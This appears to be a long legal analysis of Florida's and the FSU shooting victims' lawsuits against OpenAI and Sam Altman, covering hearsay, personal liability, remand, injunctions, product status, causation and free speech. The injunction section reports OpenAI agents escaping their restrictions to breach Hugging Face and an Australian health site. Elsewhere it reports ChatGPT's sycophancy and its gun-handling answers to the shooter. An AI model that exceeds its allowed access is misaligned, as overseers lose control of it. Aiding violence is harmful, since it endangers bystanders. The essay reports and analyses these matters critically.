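Besides the penalties, Florida wants damages, its legal costs and permanent orders against the practices it complains of. One order would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 unless it notifies their parents, gets the parents' consent and lets them see the data. Another would bar the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them.

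### How Florida uses the New Yorker profile

Florida first mentions the profile in paragraph 32, where it introduces Altman. The state writes that his "pattern of deception and disregard for safety were exposed" in an article based on interviews with more than a hundred people who had first-hand knowledge of his conduct. It then quotes the board member who said he had "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving someone.

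Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz deliberately left open whether Altman's critics were right, so Florida overstates their conclusions by using the word "exposed". Florida also leaves out that the board member it quotes is anonymous. It puts the quotation straight after the number of interviews, so a reader could mistake one person's opinion for a summary of what a hundred people said.

After that, the state relies on the profile throughout its account of Altman's career. Of the complaint's 128 footnotes, 23 cite the profile. They support claims about Loopt, Y Combinator, the computing power OpenAI promised its safety researchers, and the board's attempt to remove Altman.

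Florida makes several mistakes in retelling this history:

- It says the board concluded that Altman was "not candid in his communications". The board's announcement said "not consistently candid", which is a milder accusation.
- It says Altman told OpenAI's president that a model did not need a safety review. In the profile, he had that conversation with Mira Murati.
- In the story about Microsoft, it says Altman denied that a safety provision had ever existed. In the profile, he denied that the contract gave Microsoft a veto, which was the thing that undermined the provision.

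None of these errors is fatal to Florida's case, and the state can correct them by amending its complaint. But they would be awkward in front of a jury, because the state is accusing someone else of being careless with the truth.

The state also had better evidence than it used. Less than a month before Florida sued, Murati testified at the Musk trial about checking Altman's claim with the general counsel. The complaint instead takes that episode from the profile and misidentifies the person involved. It does cite a transcript of Ilya Sutskever's sworn deposition about his memo, and Tasha McCauley's testimony at the same trial about a "toxic culture of lying".

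### What would count as evidence at trial?

A complaint lists what one side intends to prove. Florida's lawyers say their allegations about OpenAI's public statements are based on personal knowledge and the rest are made "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them but did not witness the events. If OpenAI files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claims fail in law, the judge will assume that the alleged facts are true. The profile can therefore help the case survive that stage even though nobody has tested it in court.

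Florida could not simply submit the New Yorker profile as evidence at trial. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The "sociopathic" quotation contains two layers of hearsay, because the board member said it to the reporters, who repeated it in print. If Florida offered only the article, Altman's lawyers could not cross-examine the board member about what the board member had seen.

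Florida would need the board member as a witness. Farrow and Marantz would almost certainly refuse to identify their source, and both Florida and New York have laws that protect journalists who refuse. The state might not need their help, because OpenAI has had few enough directors that the state's lawyers could question all of them under oath. Once identified, the board member could testify about what Altman said at a meeting and how it differed from the facts. A judge would be much less likely to allow an opinion on whether Altman resembles a sociopath, because it could prejudice a jury and would prove very little.

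Florida's complaint introduces Altman's past by calling OpenAI's misconduct "unsurprising given the storied history" of its chief executive. That is an argument from character, which the rules of evidence generally forbid. A party can't prove that a man lied on one occasion by showing that he is the sort of person who lies. A court may admit earlier incidents for a narrower purpose, such as proving that he knew about a danger or that a false statement was not an accident.

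None of the ten counts covers misleading a board of directors. The closest is Florida's claim that OpenAI falsely told consumers that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The profile's stories about safety approvals could support that claim, but the ones about Loopt and Y Combinator hardly could.

At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman allegedly said that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 that it had not. To use this allegation, Florida would want testimony from a director who attended and the panel's records of which features it had approved. It would also need a public statement about testing that was false for the same reason, and some evidence that the statement mattered to consumers in Florida. With all of that, the state would have a proper deception case without needing to tell the jury about Altman's personality.

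Florida can more easily use some of the other material as evidence. A party usually can't keep out its own statements by calling them hearsay, so anyone who heard Altman say "I can't change my personality" could repeat it in court. The general counsel's written message contradicting Altman might be admissible against OpenAI, because the general counsel was an employee writing about his work. It could be harder to use against Altman personally, and Florida might have to call the general counsel to testify.

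### When is Altman personally liable?

In Florida, an executive is liable for a company's lawbreaking only if he took part in it. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a state appeal court held that someone who sues an individual under FDUTPA must allege that the individual participated directly in the improper dealings. Under federal consumer cases, which Florida's courts take into account, people who knew about a deceptive practice and had the authority to control it can also be liable. An executive can also be liable for negligence if his own acts were careless, even if he did them on the company's behalf.

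Florida tries to meet both versions of the FDUTPA test. It alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated" in the wrongdoing and also that he generally controlled and approved it. Much of this only describes a chief executive's job. The complaint gives no example or source for its claim that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to approve.

The most specific allegation concerns the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. According to Florida, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model and moved its own launch to the day before, which left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. Florida alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them". If Florida can prove this, it will have the basis for a personal claim, because Altman will have made a safety decision himself. The state cites an employee's complaint that OpenAI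 planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and an admission by the company's safety team that the testing was "squeezed". Those sources support the claim that OpenAI rushed, but Florida cites nothing for the claim that Altman himself overruled the staff.

Florida would also have to connect that decision with harm. The state lists five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine and the Tumbler Ridge killer. Phoenix Ikner is not on the list, so the state does not claim the rushed launch led to the shooting at Florida State.

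Altman could argue that he should not have to defend himself in Florida because he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court held that the state's courts could not hear a negligence claim against the out-of-state chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven, because he had made the disputed decisions outside Florida and on the company's behalf. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Florida may find the exception harder to use because it left Altman out of the fraud count, although the state could argue that wilful deception under FDUTPA is close enough to qualify.

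### OpenAI's reply and the move to federal court

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by describing its protections for young users, including age prediction and tools for parents. "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back," a spokesperson told Law360, "but we're committed to getting this right." The statement did not address the accusations about Altman's honesty, and Altman does not appear to have responded separately.

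OpenAI's first legal step was to move the case from Highlands County to a federal court in Fort Pierce. In July, Florida asked that court to send the case back. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to cause delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

The dispute was about COPPA, a federal statute. One of Florida's counts depends on whether OpenAI broke it, and a defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the claims arise under federal law. Florida had prepared for this by writing in the complaint that it was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and was citing COPPA only as a standard for judging what is unfair under FDUTPA. If Florida had sued under COPPA itself, it would have had to go to federal court.

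In September, Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court, ruling that the consumer protection claims belonged there even though they relied on children's privacy law (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state-law claim does not become federal just because a federal rule is part of the argument.

The remand decided where the case would be heard, not whether OpenAI broke the law. The dispute over venue had taken up most of the summer. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that it complied with COPPA, or that COPPA preempts Florida's claim. After the ruling, other attorneys general who want to keep their cases in state court could write their complaints the same way.

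### The request to stop new models

On 28 September, two weeks after the remand became public, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists further requests, including limits on ChatGPT's use of first-person language and on its tendency to prolong conversations. Florida wants the order to bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

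This goes well beyond the June complaint, which did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from building models. The state also now relies on different evidence, namely incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got past their restrictions. They include a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and unauthorised access to an Australian government health site. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state also cites tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those examined so far are not known to have done real-world harm.

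Florida ties all this to the public nuisance count, since it has little to do with misleading advertisements or children's data. The state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and says that only "the grace of the Almighty" has kept one of the company's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. This is a risky legal argument, because an injunction is supposed to prevent a likely harm, and saying that disaster has been avoided by luck is not evidence that it is about to happen.

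The cleverer part of the motion uses OpenAI's own words. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces part of an Ars Technica report, describes three of the sources:

- "An Alien Mind", an essay that OpenAI published, calls for enforced slowdowns in the development of the most advanced AI if they prove necessary.
- An open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies makes a similar call.
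- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said on joining OpenAI's board in September that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Florida concludes that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction and have asked the government "to tie them to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

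In a brief reply, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI has endorsed the injunction, because a company can sincerely support rules for its whole industry and still oppose an order that applies only to itself. If OpenAI alone had to stop, its competitors would carry on, and the danger Christiano described might hardly change.

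That answer is weaker against the state's other use of the same statements. OpenAI can't easily tell a judge that the risks are imaginary when its own essay and one of its directors have described them as serious. The statements OpenAI published itself are also easier to get into evidence than anything in the profile. Christiano's remark is less certain to be admitted, because he may have been speaking only for himself.

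A judge who accepted that the danger was real would still have to decide whether a Florida state court should control research in California. Someone would have to specify which outside body could approve the guardrails and what standard it should apply. OpenAI would probably also object that the state is asking for more in a temporary order than in its complaint.

The request about minors is closer to the original case, but it has also expanded. In June, Florida wanted parental consent for children under 13. The injunction would apparently shut out even a 17-year-old whose parents approve of ChatGPT, and OpenAI might have to ask adults for proof of age to enforce it. Limits on prolonging conversations would be hard to write, since a follow-up question can be a way to keep someone online or to find out what they need.

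Shortly before Florida filed its motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Uthmeier can cite the pause as proof that stopping is possible and that OpenAI itself thought it necessary, while OpenAI can argue that the pause proves no order is needed. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have heard or ruled on the motion.

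## What do the victims claim, and how does OpenAI defend itself?

At least four people have sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee over the Florida State shooting. Vandana Joshi lost her husband in it, and Elizabeth Mall, Madison Askins and Reese Gourley survived with injuries. They want compensation, whereas the state's lawsuit is mostly about consumer protection.

OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the victims' suits before trial. In September 2026 it filed a motion to dismiss one woman's suit, apparently Joshi's. Law360 reported that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three more in October, which would account for the other plaintiffs. OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one".

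### Who is suing?

| Plaintiff | Suit | Harm | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandana Joshi | May 2026 | Death of her husband, Tiru Chabba | Phoenix Ikner |
| Elizabeth Mall | July 2026 | Injured by Ikner's shots | Sam Altman |
| Madison Askins | July 2026 | Injured by Ikner's shots | Sam Altman |
| Reese Gourley | August 2026 | Shot by Ikner | More than a dozen OpenAI affiliates |

Joshi is suing on behalf of herself, the couple's two young children and Chabba's estate. She wants compensation for the family's loss of his support and companionship, his lost earnings, and his medical and funeral costs. In six of her eight counts, she accuses OpenAI alone of negligence, gross negligence, defective and negligent design, failure to warn, and giving Ikner access to something he was likely to misuse. The other two are a battery claim against Ikner and a wrongful death claim against all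 the defendants.

Mall and Askins filed almost identical complaints on 14 July. They say that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting, and they blame Altman personally for decisions about its design and safety. They did not sue Ikner, possibly for a procedural reason. Their claims arise under state law, so a federal court can hear them only if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant. Mall, Askins and Ikner are all Floridians. Joshi comes from South Carolina, so this rule did not prevent a federal suit against Ikner.

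Gourley was a student at the university and lives in Pennsylvania. She wants punitive damages as well as compensation for her physical injuries, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

### Did OpenAI owe the victims a duty?

To win a negligence claim, the victims have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care. None of them was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had never heard of them.

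That does not rule out a duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a case about a man whose trenching machine hit an underground cable, Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care to reduce it. Joshi similarly argues that OpenAI had a duty to "any other foreseeable persons" not to distribute a product that would encourage its users to hurt people.

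OpenAI replies, according to Law360, that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. American courts do not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and the exceptions, such as the California therapist's duty to warn, mostly depend on a special relationship. The defense is weaker against the claim about ChatGPT's own messages, because answering questions about guns is an act, and a company can owe a duty to act carefully even if it has no duty to rescue anyone.

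Joshi also argues that OpenAI took on a special duty by making it its mission to benefit "all of humanity". This is unlikely to persuade a judge, because when courts hold people to services they volunteered to perform, it is usually because somebody relied on a specific service. If a mission statement were enough, OpenAI would owe a duty to everyone alive, and a competitor could avoid that duty by not adopting such a mission. OpenAI's monitoring of users would be a better basis for the argument, since Askins quotes the company's description of a team that reviews threats and can take action. But OpenAI published that description four months after the shooting, so nobody could have relied on it in April 2025.

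The count about giving Ikner access relies on an old rule called negligent entrustment. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a woman could sue K-Mart for selling a rifle to her former boyfriend while he was drunk, after he shot her with it. Joshi says OpenAI similarly supplied ChatGPT to a man it "knew or should have known" was dangerous, when it could have suspended his account.

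The clerk in the K-Mart case had the drunk man in front of him, but nobody is known to have read Ikner's messages before the attack. Joshi therefore has to argue that OpenAI "should have known", and persuade a jury that a careful company would have noticed him. The families suing over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have a much easier task on this point, because OpenAI's staff had discussed that killer's messages and decided not to call the police. Tim Marple, who used to work on the OpenAI team that looks for threats, told Michigan Public that the Canadian case showed the "moral hazard" of leaving authority over safety to a company like OpenAI. He wants laws that make reporting mandatory, which would settle much of the argument about duty for future victims but not for the people suing now.

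### Is ChatGPT a product?

The victims' strict product liability claims, like Florida's, depend on ChatGPT legally being a product. Joshi points out that OpenAI's website calls it one, that the company advertises it to the public and supplies unlimited identical copies, and that users open it by tapping an icon on a device. These facts show that people buy and sell ChatGPT much as they do other consumer software, but they do not settle whether it is legally a product. People buy and sell electronic books in the same way, and courts have been reluctant to treat the contents of books as products.

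The best-known example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for errors in them. The court distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because the charts were technical tools, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. ChatGPT explains things in words, as the encyclopedia did, but like the charts it is also a tool, and it responds to what its user does.

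A more recent case helps the victims more. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled that the app counted as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in it.

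Askins and Mall seem to have written their complaints with this distinction in mind. They describe sycophancy, personality, memory and the system for sending conversations to human reviewers as design features that OpenAI's engineers control. They say the engineers can "adjust the dial" on sycophancy. They are right that OpenAI can adjust it, since the company withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too flattering. But in both complaints they wrongly say that OpenAI went back to the flattering version.

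The distinction is hard to apply to Ikner's conversations. The explanation that a Glock has no separate safety is information that a chatbot with no memory or personality would also have given, so a claim based only on that answer looks like a claim about content. The failure to connect a question about "3 plus at fsu" with the questions about guns that followed is easier to describe as a defect in the app. The victims' best product claim is therefore that ChatGPT and its monitoring system failed to act on the conversation as a whole.

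Even a complete win for OpenAI on this point would not end the cases, because ordinary negligence does not require a product and can also apply to services.

### What should OpenAI have done differently?

Joshi answers this in much more detail than Florida does in its complaint. She lists about a dozen safety measures, including filters that check an answer before the user sees it, software that tries to work out a user's intentions, and a memory that tracks signs of danger across conversations. When someone might hurt other people, ChatGPT would hand the conversation to a human moderator, who could decide whether to call the police. She even suggests instructing the model not to explain how to shoot someone in the head.

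Several of these measures might have changed what happened on the morning of the attack. OpenAI has since introduced something close to the memory for danger signs, which makes it harder to argue that this was impossible, though the company could say it was not yet practical in early 2025. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they may allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company denies this.

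Other items on the list are less convincing. Joshi proposes training the model on human feedback, which OpenAI already did. Askins and Mall blame that kind of training for making chatbots sycophantic, because the people who rate answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt notice this conflict. Both claims could be partly right, since the effect depends on what the raters reward, but an expert witness would have to explain which kind of feedback OpenAI should have used.

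Joshi also says that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported having less time to test o3 and o4-mini than earlier models and no access to their internal reasoning. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. These facts might help show a careless attitude at the company, but they have little to do with Ikner. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day before the shooting, so they could have written only the last few of the answers he received over a year. METR was also concerned with catastrophic risks, so a longer test might not have found that ChatGPT would answer questions about news coverage of a shooting.

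Joshi's weakest product claim is that OpenAI failed to warn people. A warning normally protects someone who can act on it, such as a cook who reads that a pan's handle gets hot. A notice that ChatGPT might help people commit violence would hardly have stopped Ikner, and it could not have helped Chabba avoid the student union. Joshi replies that warnings would have helped bystanders, the police and "OpenAI itself" detect danger earlier. But OpenAI does not need its own warning, and the police would have learned nothing about Ikner from a general notice.

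That count also contains puzzling passages about ChatGPT producing material that targets "real individuals" and feeding a fixation on them. The published messages contain nothing like that. These passages would fit a stalking case better, and OpenAI can fairly question their relevance to this one.

### Did Ikner's decision break the chain of causation?

OpenAI's argument about the criminal use of facts is partly about causation. Someone who commits a deliberate crime is normally responsible for it, and the law often treats the crime as breaking the link between someone else's earlier mistake and the harm. For example, a library that lends a chemistry textbook to a bomber has not legally caused the explosion.

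A crime does not break the causal link if it was a foreseeable result of the mistake. The K-Mart customer also chose to pull the trigger, but the shop could still be liable because the risk that he would shoot someone was the reason not to sell him a rifle. Joshi therefore argues that OpenAI knew people might use ChatGPT maliciously, and that Ikner did so in a foreseeable way.

OpenAI says it could not have foreseen this attack by this man, although it could foresee that some user would ask for help with violence, which is why it trained ChatGPT to refuse. That defense is probably not enough on its own, because Florida courts do not generally require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an injury would happen. OpenAI's stronger argument is that Ikner's questions looked like ordinary requests for facts, and that a duty to refuse them would make ChatGPT useless to hunters, journalists and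 nervous students.

Even if the shooting was foreseeable, the victims must prove that better conduct by OpenAI would probably have prevented their injuries. They offer several theories of how it would have, and the evidence for each is different.

One claim is that ChatGPT gave Ikner practical help. The most shocking example is its answer about the shotgun safety three minutes before the attack, but this does almost nothing to prove causation because, by Joshi's own account, the shotgun did not fire. The advice about the Glock is more relevant because Ikner killed Chabba with that gun. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT told him the Glock was made to be "quick to use under stress" and that he should keep his finger off the trigger until he was ready to shoot. A jury would have to believe that he could not, or would not, have fired the gun without this advice.

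Joshi also claims that months of friendliness and agreement from ChatGPT made him more willing to attack. She quotes no message in which it approved of a shooting, so she will need to produce one or find an expert who can explain the effect without one.

The remaining theory is that OpenAI should have alerted the police, which is hard to prove. Suppose four things had to happen to prevent the shooting: the software had to flag Ikner's questions, a reviewer had to read them in time, the reviewer had to call the police, and officers had to find him before he started shooting. If each step was 80% likely once the one before it had happened, the chance of all four is about 41%. The victims would lose on this theory because that is below 50%, even though each step was likely. These numbers are invented, and jurors do not usually multiply probabilities, but OpenAI's lawyers can take them through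 the steps one at a time.

The victims can combine these theories, since refusing to answer Ikner, challenging him and passing his messages to a reviewer would each have been a chance to stop him. They also do not have to prove that OpenAI was the only cause. Joshi says that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor", which can be true even if Ikner is mostly to blame.

### Does free speech protect ChatGPT's answers?

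OpenAI appears to have used the First Amendment as a defense, which stops the government, including its courts, from punishing most speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October the widow told the court the amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit.

The First Amendment would almost certainly protect a newspaper that printed the same facts about guns and media coverage. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal judge in Miami dismissed a suit claiming that violent television had led a 15-year-old boy to kill his neighbour. Speech loses protection when the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed, but nobody has shown that OpenAI had that intent.

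The victims might instead rely on *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a case about *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A murderer had followed its instructions, and a federal appeals court in Virginia let the families of the people he killed sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI would not concede that, and ChatGPT mostly helps people who are not planning crimes.

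All of this assumes that ChatGPT's answers are speech, which is disputed. A person who writes a manual chooses the words to express something. OpenAI chose the training methods and the rules, but nobody there chose the words that Ikner read or knew that ChatGPT would produce them. ChatGPT has no free speech rights. OpenAI can reply that its rules reflect human choices about what a good answer looks like, and that users have a right to receive information whoever or whatever wrote it. The second reply seems stronger, because a law against chatbots criticising the president would plainly threaten free speech, even though no human wrote the criticism.

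In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. She had not decided that the output was unprotected, so the company could have raised the defence again later. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) reported in April that American courts had yet to decide the question definitively.

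A judge may be able to avoid it. If the victims claim that OpenAI should have had a working system for passing dangerous conversations to a reviewer, they are not asking the court to punish any particular sentence. OpenAI would answer that such a system could only prevent harm that comes from what people do after reading ChatGPT's words. That answer is persuasive for the claims about the gun advice. It is much less persuasive for a claim that OpenAI failed to call the police, because that failure would have been just as serious if ChatGPT had refused every question.

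### What about Section 230?

If Ikner had got his advice from a stranger's post on a social network, Section 230 would probably have protected the network from a suit like Joshi's.

She answered this defence in advance in her complaint, which repeatedly misnumbers the law as 203. ChatGPT wrote its own answers to Ikner, and she argues that the law protects a company only for other people's information, not for anything the company helped to create "in whole or in part".

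It is unclear whether OpenAI has raised Section 230. Law360's summaries of its motions do not mention it, and OpenAI would have good reasons to leave it out. To invoke it, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges other people's writing from its training data. That argument might work for a passage quoted word for word from a website, but not for ChatGPT's prediction about news coverage of a shooting at Florida State. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect content an AI generates, though the court did not rule on the point.

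The Section 230 defence is also hard to reconcile with the free speech argument. To claim First Amendment protection as a speaker, OpenAI has to say that ChatGPT's answers are in some sense its own expression, but Section 230 covers only information that comes from someone else. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this reasoning against TikTok, holding that if its recommendations were its own speech, Section 230 did not cover them. That decision does not bind courts in Florida. OpenAI could also avoid the contradiction by basing its free speech argument only on its users' right to receive information.

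### What do other rulings suggest?

The Character.AI decision is the closest guide, because it came from another federal court applying Florida law. Judge Conway let most of the mother's case go ahead, including the product and negligence claims. The judges in Tallahassee do not have to follow her, and no appeals court reviewed the decision before the company and the family agreed to settle in January 2026.

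The cases also differ in important ways. The app harmed the boy who used it, a child who had formed a close attachment to a character, whereas Ikner was an adult who hurt other people, and the most damaging messages in his case are factual. So the product ruling may carry over to the victims' claims about memory and monitoring, but OpenAI can argue that a third party committed the crime, a defense Character Technologies did not have.

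OpenAI won a libel case in Georgia in the same month as the Character.AI ruling. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and had not believed the claim. That reasoning will not help OpenAI much here, because Ikner would hardly complain that the answers were wrong, and most of them seem to have been right.

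Juries have recently been willing to blame technology companies for how they design their services. Martin notes in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children who used them. Because those children were users, the verdict does not answer OpenAI's point about third parties, but it shows that a case about design can reach a jury even when much of what people see on the service is speech.

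More courts will soon face similar questions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week.

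Given these precedents, the Florida State victims have a fair chance of keeping some of their claims in court. A judge who follows the Character.AI ruling could dismiss the claims about factual answers and missing warnings but allow those about negligent design and monitoring. Causation would then be the victims' biggest problem at trial. Joshi does not yet have to prove that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, but merely asserting causation is not enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

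The victims' suits may be decided differently, since the initials in the case numbers indicate that the court originally assigned Joshi's, Mall's and Askins's suits to three different judges. No judge appears to have ruled on either of OpenAI's motions by early December 2026. If any of the suits survives, the victims' lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal records and question its staff under oath, and could find out whether OpenAI's software ever flagged Ikner's account.
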